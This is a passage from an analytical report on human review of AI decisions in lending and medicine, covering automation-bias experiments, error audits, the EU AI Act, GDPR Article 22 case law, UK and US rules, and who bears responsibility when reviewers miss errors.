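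Radiologists in one study were most accurate when the AI's answer came with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a brief diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

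The researchers' figures only partly support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. The reasoning evidently didn't help them reject more wrong answers. When both the diagnosis and the reasons for it were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the brief answer. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did better partly because GPT-4 was right more often, in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a brief answer.

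The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It disappeared when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, but this restriction also removed the cases where its help mattered most.

The list of five diagnoses did the most harm. When GPT-4's first choice and its reasons were wrong, radiologists followed that choice 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about diagnoses that aren't on it. If they are right, a hospital that displays alternatives to encourage doubt could reduce it instead.

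### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing interrupts a reviewer's habit of accepting the AI's answer, for example by having them record their own answer first or by showing an explanation only on request. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) report that it reduced overreliance on AI advice in an experiment where participants changed the ingredients of meals to lower the carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI.

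Cau and Spano report that the benefit was uneven. People who enjoy effortful thinking generally did better at the meal task than those who don't, even though they liked and trusted the forcing less than plain explanations. Those who don't enjoy such thinking found the task much more demanding. Forcing might therefore help a deployer's most careful reviewers and mainly annoy the others.

Later results are mixed. Recording an answer first didn't help the doctors who listened to heart sounds. Everyone in the loan experiment by He and colleagues answered first, yet explanations still led most of them to abandon correct answers. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who hadn't yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues that gave doctors an AI opinion either before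 or after their own. Doctors did better with either order than with conventional resources, but neither order was automatically better than the AI alone.

The results may be mixed partly because committing to an answer makes people defend it, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a reviewer is right in only 40 of 230 disagreements with a more accurate AI. If answering first makes the reviewer keep their own answer in an extra 10% of the disagreements where they are right and an extra 10% of those where they are wrong, they catch 4 more errors but overturn 19 more correct outputs. Answering first would help a reviewer who is usually right when they disagree with the AI.

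Recording answers first also shows the deployer how well its reviewers do alone and whether their skill is fading. A sample of cases is enough for this, so a bank could ask for first answers on a random tenth of its files and avoid most of the extra work.

### A traffic light from other models

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge, a gentler change that reviewers are free to ignore. They randomly assigned 72 physicians, all trained in AI, to assess six written cases with or without the nudge. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The nudge showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the averaged judgements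 of three language models from different families.

Graders who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the nudge group 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). The true gain could be large or barely noticeable. Physicians in the nudge group saw both parts of the nudge, so the trial can't show which one helped. The score measures reasoning rather than the share of errors caught. If all six cases counted equally and the whole gain came from the three flawed ones, the gain on those three would be about 15 points.

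A case-specific light, unlike a general warning, gives the reviewer new evidence about the case. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the light turns red for 40 of those and for 95 of the 950 correct outputs. About 30% of the red cases are then wrong, compared with about 1% of the green ones, so a reviewer with little time can focus on the red cases.

The trial probably overstates how well this method would work in ordinary use. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Real errors overlap much more between language models. If the light turned red for only 20 of the 50 errors, the reviewer would see a reassuring green light beside the other 30.

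Training alone seems to give reviewers only weak protection against AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all received AI training. Those who got flawed recommendations still scored 14 points lower than those who got correct ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have narrowed the gap.

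### Showing less of the score

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) explains how reviewers who misuse a precise number can decide better with less information. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying a loan, and the officer gains as much from approving a good loan as from refusing a bad one. Approving is the better bet, but an officer who finds 55% alarmingly low may refuse. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50%, the officer can't distinguish this applicant from one at 90% and is more likely to approve both.

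The threshold should be the score at which someone who knew nothing else would switch from refusing to approving. That is 50% if a bank earns as much on a good loan as it loses on a default, and 80% if it loses four times as much.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested simplified AI scores with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who judged simplified versions of real applications and earned $0.10 for each correct decision. Some saw no AI output, some saw the exact score, and the rest saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Those with the 50% threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than those with the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. The 30% and 70% thresholds did worse, so simplifying the score at an arbitrary point isn't enough.

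However, the participants had no useful information that the model lacked, so their best strategy was to agree with it every time. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between decisions made with the exact score and the best possible decisions, which implies that participants were still about 6 points short. The simplified signal helped by getting people to defer more to the model, so the experiment doesn't show that the signal helps anyone catch a model's errors.

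When a bank's officers learn something new from applicants, hiding the score makes it harder for them to weigh what they learn. An officer who hears mildly bad news should perhaps refuse an applicant with a 51% chance of repaying, but would need very strong evidence to refuse one with a 95% chance. If the officer sees only which side of a single threshold the score falls on, the two applicants look identical. A middle band for doubtful cases, like the yellow light in German banks, restores some of the missing information.

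The same signal may not suit everyone either. Men gained nearly four times as much from AI assistance as women, although both did about equally well without it. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a threshold for each specialist would add another 2.5 points, but they didn't test this statistical prediction.

### Planted errors

Reviewers who almost never see an error have little reason to keep looking. Airports address this with software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. The screener gets practice and prompt feedback, and the airport gets a record of how many inserted weapons each screener finds. It is harder to show that this helps screeners find more real weapons, because nobody knows how many get through.

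In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies do something similar with AI outputs and share the results anonymously with the whole team. He also recommends passing reviews between teams and looking for errors that reviewers missed. These proposals are sensible, but he reports no trial of them in a bank.

Bainbridge opposed making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A bank that plants errors avoids some of this problem if it tells officers afterwards which errors it planted, so that they don't blame the model for them.

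Suppose a bank plants 60 errors and its officers catch 24. The estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 53%. The bank can be fairly sure that its officers miss a lot, but not whether they miss nearly half or nearly three-quarters. The number of planted errors it needs for a margin of error *m* is

*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *m*²,

where *d* is the expected detection rate. For a margin of five percentage points and a rate of 40%, that comes to about 370.

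Smaller audits can easily mislead. If officers catch 30 of 60 errors after a training course, up from 40%, the 10-point improvement has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Comparing individual officers is even harder. If ten equally good officers catch 40% of errors on average and each gets six planted errors, about two of them would catch one or none by chance alone, and a manager might well send those two for retraining unnecessarily.

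To plant 370 errors in 2% of files, the bank needs 18,500 files. It could plant them more often, but officers who expect an error in every tenth file will look harder than they would in normal work, and the audit will overstate their usual detection rate. They may also start to reject more correct outputs, so the bank needs to check a sample of the files without planted errors that officers overrode during the audit.

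Planted errors may also differ from the real errors reviewers need to catch. The people who write them need to know the right answer, so they tend to choose mistakes such as a misplaced decimal point or a missing payslip. Nobody can plant lending's most common error, a wrong prediction about an ordinary applicant, because nothing in the file looks wrong. Real errors also cluster in cases that people find difficult, while a planted one may be in an easy file, where it stands out. A bank could reuse errors from its own past cases, but only the ones somebody noticed.

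Someone must also remove each planted error before it takes effect. This is easy with a loan file that can wait until tomorrow. But a triage nurse acts on a patient's case right away, so a hospital would have to use simulated patients, whom the nurse may treat differently.

### Fewer cases and more time

Another approach is to leave the easy cases to the AI and send only the uncertain ones to people. Suppose an AI system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 30 of those errors are among the 100 cases it is least sure about. If a person decides those 100 cases instead and gets 80 right, they make 20 errors rather than 30, and total errors fall from 50 to 40. The reviewer can also spend ten times as long on each case as they could if they checked all 1,000.

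The other 20 errors never reach a reviewer. Selective referral works only as well as the system measures its own uncertainty, and the reviewer has to judge the referred cases better than the system does. The deployer can check both by also sending the reviewer a small random sample of the confident cases, without saying which cases those are. If 900 confident cases include 20 errors, a sample of 50 would contain about one error on average, so a bank would need to keep sampling for months.

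Showing reviewers the system's confidence is a riskier way to use the same information. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, participants relied much more on the AI when it displayed high confidence. The AI's stated accuracy was 83%, but it was right in only 63% of the cases they saw.

Limiting caseloads is the most obvious change, but few studies have tested it directly. The indirect evidence comes from the flight simulator, where people caught most failures when monitoring was their only task, and from the Chinese loan officers, who added less in the busiest hours. An officer with 160 files in an eight-hour day has 3 minutes for each, and giving each file 10 minutes would require more than three times as many officers. Patrick Hall of George Washington University, speaking to American Banker, gives the example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in 3 minutes and a person who then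 spends 11 hours verifying them, which leaves the bank no better off than if it had prepared them by hand.

Better AI can also make careful review more expensive. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive rises sharply as AI gets more reliable. Suppose checking a case takes effort worth €1 to the reviewer and always reveals an error if there is one, and the reviewer earns a bonus only for finding an error. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least €20 if the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and at least €200 if it is wrong in 0.5%. The researchers conclude that a rational company might rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

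### Watching thousands of outcomes

Some errors that reviewers could hardly see in a single case are easy to find across many cases. If a model predicts that 4% of 5,000 similar loans will default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults, with chance variation normally between about 173 and 227. If 260 borrowers default, something has probably changed, though a recession could push up defaults without any fault in the model. An officer who handled 100 of those loans would see about five defaults instead of four and wouldn't notice the problem.

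Since defaults can take years, a bank also needs earlier signs, such as payments missed in the first months or a sudden change in who applies. It should break the figures down by group, because a model can stay accurate on average while getting worse for seasonal workers. It also has to keep the AI's original output alongside the final decision. If officers refuse many of the people a model wrongly approves, those errors won't appear in the default figures, and the bank may conclude that it no longer needs the officers.

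Hospitals can do much of the checking before they start using a system. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* mentions an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings. A hospital that tested it on its own past X-rays would discover the problem quickly, while a radiologist who saw one odd result at a time might not. But these tests require staff and expertise that many smaller hospitals don't have.

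### When to stop reviewing every case

An audit can also show that routine review introduces more errors than it corrects. Suppose the bank whose officers caught 40% of planted errors finds that they also override 2% of correct outputs, and the model is wrong in 3% of cases. Per 1,000 files, the officers correct about 12 errors and introduce about 19. Even if they caught 53% of errors, the top of the confidence interval, they would correct only about 16. So if real errors are no easier to catch than planted ones, 60 planted errors are enough to show that this review makes decisions less accurate, though too few to measure the detection rate precisely.

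The review could still be worth keeping if a missed error does much more harm than a false override. Otherwise, the bank should limit it to errors that officers catch reliably, such as wrong inputs, or stop checking every file. The bank could still hear appeals, examine random samples and suspend the model when the outcomes look wrong.

According to a summary in The Regulatory Review, W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight of medical AI relies on clinicians to catch the errors that regulators and hospitals miss, but that most clinicians lack the expertise or the time. He adds that explanatory tools often fail to show clinicians that a model is biased, and that teaching them about AI won't remove automation bias. For now, he wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, with training and support. In the longer term,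 he wants developers to test medical AI with minimal clinician oversight, as a tool that has to work safely by itself. Experts would then audit random samples of its results.

His strongest point concerns places with few specialists. A clinic without a radiologist has little use for a system that is safe only under a radiologist's supervision, but a system that had passed a test without supervision could give the clinic's patients a service they would otherwise lack.

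In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) agree that clinicians can't be the failsafe. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while the AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's answer may lead to needless care, while rejecting it means extra paperwork and the risk of delaying a cancer diagnosis. One can agree that this is a bad arrangement and still keep the endocrinologist, who has examined the patient and may know something the AI doesn't.

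One good objection to Price's longer-term plan is that the clinics with the fewest specialists often serve patients whom the training data represent poorly. Price notes that developers disclosed the racial make-up of their data for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2012 and 2020. Tests at well-funded hospitals could therefore be a poor guide to how AI would perform in the places where unsupervised use would help most. Price could reply, correctly, that developers should run the tests in those places, but that would be expensive.

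Random audits also find errors late. A clinician who notices a wrong result can sometimes protect that patient, while an auditor usually protects only later ones. Audits also need large samples to detect rare errors. If auditors check 3,000 random cases and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a system that handles a million patients a year could still make nearly 1,000 serious errors annually. Reviewing every case is justified only if clinicians would catch enough of those errors without overriding too many correct results. A good trial of Price's proposal would therefore compare the AI with and without routine review on the same kinds of patients.

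## What does the law require of reviewers and their employers?

A European lender may have to keep having its officers review a model's decisions even if it finds that they make those decisions worse. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that score borrowers or triage emergency patients. The Act places nearly all the duties on companies. The provider has to build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer has to find, train and support the people who oversee it. No article requires reviewers to catch a particular share of errors.

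### The five abilities in Article 14

An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, these include evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores (except to detect fraud), triaging emergency patients, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. The Act doesn't count a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so the traffic light systems at many German banks may fall outside the Act.

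The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. It is reasonable to expect them to understand known limits, such as a credit model having been built on data from very few seasonal workers. It is much less realistic to expect them to notice drift, which most of the doctors in the heart-sound experiment missed. A bank should give the job of detecting drift to whoever monitors its overall results.

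Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness helped Skitka's students a little but didn't eliminate the bias. A provider can easily show that it put a warning in the manual, but an inspector can hardly check whether a nurse had it in mind during a night shift. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how difficult this duty is to enforce and whether the law should require awareness of the bias or regulate the risk itself.

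The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. An officer misinterprets a score of 70 by reading it as a 70% chance of repayment when the score only ranks applicants. But an officer can understand what a 5% risk of default means and still not know whether 5% is right for this applicant.

Overseers must be free to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. An override function isn't enough if managers discourage people from using it. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment services used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

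Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system or stop it safely. A lender can easily stop a scoring model if it has people to take over the files, but many car lenders didn't have them during the pandemic. It would make little sense to let one triage nurse switch off the system for a whole hospital. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" seem to let the hospital give nurses the power to override the system and someone else the power to stop it.

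The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks matter because working in pairs didn't help Skitka's students, who were looking at the same machine. The EDPS distinguishes a second reviewer who checks the first one's decision from two reviewers who judge at the same time without knowing each other's answers. The second arrangement better protects against reviewers copying each other, although both may still copy the AI.

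### What providers and deployers each have to do

Article 14 mainly concerns how the provider designs and supplies the system. The deployer's duties are on the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight measures | Builds them into the system or identifies them for the deployer | Carries them out and organises its own staff |
| Reviewers | Supplies a system they can understand, interpret, override and stop | Chooses people with competence, training, authority and support |
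| Input data | Writes the instructions for use | Ensures that data under its control are relevant and representative |
| Problems in use | Receives the deployer's reports | Monitors the system, reports serious incidents and suspends use if it may present a risk |
| People affected | Gives the deployer information about the system | Tells people that it is using the system in decisions about them |

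Authorities can fine either company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching its duties. A nurse or loan officer faces no fine under these rules, though their employer may discipline them.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act relies too heavily on providers to deal with automation bias. Many causes of that bias lie in the workplace. A provider can design a clear screen, but it doesn't decide that an officer must finish 160 files a day. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring "necessary support", which could reasonably include time. But it sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, so an inspector would have to argue that three minutes per file was too little for that job.

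Deployers may also try to meet the duty with paperwork alone. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that when firms are asked about their oversight, they point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person has the training or authority to do it.

A willing deployer may still lack the information it needs. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hypothetical hiring system built around another company's language model. The company that builds the hiring system is responsible for complying with the Act but may be unable to get the technical details from the model's developer. The employer that buys the system then has even less information. Banks that buy scoring models whose formulas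 the vendor keeps secret already have a milder form of this problem.

The Act also treats a bank as having met the general duty to monitor the system if the bank complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but monitoring for drift then depends on how well those older rules cover it.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring and emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Software that reads scans will often fall under the later date because it is a medical device.

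According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act will apply to systems already in service on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep an old scoring model outside the rules by leaving its design largely unchanged. This is an unfortunate incentive, because rebuilding a model is the usual way to correct drift.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Under these guidelines, a system can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which remains high-risk even if a manager signs off on every hire, because it materially influences the decision. The Act exempts some systems on its list, such as those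 that do only narrow preparatory tasks. But Hogan Lovells explains that providers can't claim an exemption just because a person oversees the system. Nor can they claim one for any system that profiles people, as credit scoring clearly does.

The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. These guidelines cover which systems are high-risk. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that advice on how to meet the duties will come separately.

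Authorities presume that a provider who follows an officially recognised technical standard meets the matching legal requirement. The Commission recognised the first standard for the AI Act in October 2026, but it covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The standard on human oversight was still a draft in September, when the German standards body listed it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026). In November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards bodies do this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

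McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that nobody says exactly how to carry out the oversight duty or enforce it. This slightly overstates the problem, since Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline*, but a bank preparing for December 2027 has no final European standard to follow. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to draw on research into automation bias. If the standards did, a provider might have to test reviewers on wrong outputs before selling a system, instead of only describing the override button.

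### When a decision is "solely" automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers simple scoring rules as well as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the recitals is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

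A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies an incentive to add a nominal human reviewer. If a bank's model refuses an applicant automatically, the applicant can demand that a person look at the case. But if an employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal, the bank can argue that a person made the decision, so Article 22 doesn't apply and the applicant has no right under it to human intervention.

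Guidelines from European data protection authorities, revised in 2018, reject token involvement and require review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This rules out an employee who just clicks to approve, but it is less clear whether it rules out one who looks at each file for two minutes and nearly always agrees.

### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this route in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

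The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges were worried about a gap in protection, because the lender usually can't explain how a bureau calculated a score, and the bureau would have no duty to explain it if only the lender's decision counted as an automated decision.

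Involving a bank employee therefore doesn't automatically take the score outside Article 22. But the court didn't define "draws strongly", and because the case involved two companies, it didn't directly settle what happens when a bank calculates the score itself and its own officer reviews it. The court's reasoning suggests that a routine sign-off wouldn't be enough there either, though a bank could argue otherwise.

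How often the officer agrees with the score is a poor test of this. An officer who is less accurate than the score and has no extra information should nearly always follow it, and so makes good decisions while drawing strongly on it. An officer who overrides the score in one file in five at random looks more independent but does more harm. The EDPS mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure is a reason to ask whether officers used their own judgement, but it isn't enough to determine whether they did.

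It would be more useful to ask what the officer could learn that the score didn't include, and whether they had time to learn it. A lender could show that its officers add information if they interview applicants, but if they have only the score, it would do better to treat the decision as automated and offer a proper appeal. The EDPS makes a similar recommendation. When reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants deployers to presume that the system is operating autonomously and apply effective oversight, though it expressly says that this advice is not an interpretation of the law.

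In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

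If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The kind of counterfactual explanation the court suggested may also give an applicant something to dispute. For example, someone who learns that a recorded missed payment caused the refusal can show that they made the payment.

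Regulators enforce these duties. In 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain properly why its system had refused credit card applications from people with good credit records.

### Changes in the EU and the UK

The new EU Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, avoids the problem with "solely". If a creditworthiness assessment involves any automated processing, the consumer can ask the lender for an explanation, give their point of view and request a review. Lenders therefore can't avoid a real review by adding a nominal reviewer. The directive doesn't cover mortgages. Article 86 of the AI Act will similarly let people ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision about them, even if a person made the final choice.

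In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender would then have less reason to add a nominal reviewer, since it could more easily admit that the decision was automated and provide the safeguards. But some applicants who now get a real decision from a person would have to ask for one. Arthur Cox reported in December 2026 that the Council, which represents the member states, had agreed on its position on the wider package of data protection changes. The package had not yet become law.

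The UK has already changed its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test has to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can define by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

Since February 2026, UK companies have also had more freedom to automate significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A UK bank therefore has less to gain from pretending that a person decides. The test still doesn't settle the hardest case, in which an experienced officer reads a file carefully but adds nothing to the model's prediction.

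### The United States

US law has no general counterpart to Article 22, but lenders must explain refusals whether or not a person reviewed them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant scored too low or didn't meet its internal standards.

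The regulation's official commentary covers lenders that use both a score and a reviewer. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the lender's reasons for refusal must come from the factors the model scored. If the applicant passes but an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer actually reviewed. An officer who overrides an approval on a vague impression will therefore struggle to give an adequate reason, which may prevent some bad overrides and a few good ones.

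The duty also requires lenders to give applicants the true reasons. Reasons produced by software that only approximates how the model reached its decision may be wrong. A reviewer could not easily spot this, so the lender has to test the software.

US guidance on model risk has also addressed overrides. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to have competent people independent of a model's developers challenge it, and to track overrides and analyse how they turned out. The regulators treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that the model needed revision. This is better than simply trying to keep overrides rare, because what officers notice can improve the model. In April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance with a more flexible version that does not cover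 generative AI.

California goes further for health insurance. Since January 2025, its Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional can make that decision, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer can't base the decision only on data about a group of patients.

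This law requires the reviewer to look at particular evidence, which is more useful than requiring "oversight", but it doesn't say how long the reviewer must spend. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed how the article described its process. A regulator could use timing records like these to show that nobody had considered a patient's history, although a doctor who spends ten minutes on a file may still defer to the AI.

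### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that such laws can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Requiring it still makes a flawed algorithm easier to adopt, because the agency can promise that a person will catch its mistakes. When the person doesn't, the agency and the vendor can blame that person instead of answering for their own choices.

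The experiments on automation bias support much of the first part of his argument, as does a European Commission study that the EDPS describes. In that study, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others with recommendations from a system that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers whom the law relies on to protect fundamental rights may therefore not be trying to protect them.

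*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far with its stronger claim that there is no evidence human oversight works. Child-welfare workers who could see the correct records caught some of a tool's errors, and the suppliers who could adjust credit limits reduced late payments. Whether review works depends heavily on what the reviewer knows, and a general requirement to have a reviewer does not address this.

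Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and give evidence that people can oversee it as the agency proposes. The public would then get to examine and approve the plan through a democratic process. The AI Act has a weaker requirement. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using a system. The assessment must describe the oversight measures but needn't test whether they work.

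The main difficulty with Green's proposal is getting the evidence. Planting enough errors to measure a detection rate is feasible for a national agency but hard for a small council. Requiring proof also favours whatever the agency does now, even if its caseworkers make more mistakes than the algorithm would. Testing the existing process by the same standard would be fairer. Green wrote about governments. A public vote on every bank's scoring model would be impractical, but a banking supervisor could ask a bank for the same evidence.

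### Dignity, appeal and discretion

The best defence of human review is that it can be worth having even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. *Humans in the Loop* (Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price II, 2023) points out that lawmakers put people into automated decisions for many reasons besides correcting errors, including to protect the dignity of the person affected. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to explain their situation to a person who can understand it and change the result, even if an algorithm makes fewer mistakes on average.

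Discretion is a different reason for human review. Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), connects it with individual justice, the idea that people deserve a decision on the merits of their own case rather than on how similar cases turned out. A benefits officer, for example, may be allowed to waive a debt that would cause hardship. No later event will show whether the waiver was correct, so a detection rate can't measure how well the officer does this job. An agency could still check whether officers waive debts consistently for people in similar situations.

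This defence has a drawback when the decision does have a right answer. If routine review raises errors from 30 to 66 per 1,000, 36 more people get a wrong decision so that everyone can have a human reviewer. That is hard to justify to those 36 on grounds of dignity, especially if none of the 1,000 ever spoke to the reviewer or knew that one existed.

The argument is therefore much stronger for appeals than for routine sign-off. An officer with three minutes per file gives no applicant a hearing. If one in 20 of those applicants appealed and the officer handled only the appeals, each could have an hour. Lenders would have to tell people clearly why they were refused and how to appeal, or mostly confident and well-informed applicants would use the process. In an emergency department, a patient whom the system wrongly sends to the back of the queue can't wait for an appeal, so someone still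 has to look at each patient straight away.

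## Who is responsible when the reviewer misses the error?

Suppose an AI system gives a woman with a dangerous infection the second-lowest urgency level. A triage nurse accepts the rating, and two hours later the woman collapses in the waiting room. Her family, the hospital's managers and a court may all ask who is responsible, but they won't all mean the same thing by the question.

### Blame, explanation, payment and repair

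The family may want to know who is to blame, meaning who did something wrong without a good excuse. They may also want someone to answer for the decision by explaining how it came about. A court asks who is legally liable, which usually means who has to pay. Someone also has a duty to repair the harm, for example by compensating the woman and changing whatever led to the error.

These responsibilities can fall on different people or organizations. The nurse may owe the family an explanation without having done anything wrong. The hospital may have to pay even if no manager made a mistake, and the provider may have to correct a model it built with reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, similarly separate blame from accountability, which is the duty to explain one's actions. They add "active responsibility", the duty to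 prevent harm.

AI can undermine one of these and leave the others intact. If the nurse can say only that the system recommended level 4 and nothing looked wrong, that may fully excuse the nurse, but it is a poor explanation because the family still doesn't know why the system chose level 4.

### When a reviewer is to blame

Philosophers traditionally set two conditions for blaming someone. The person must have had control over what happened, and must have known, or been able to find out, the facts that made the action wrong.

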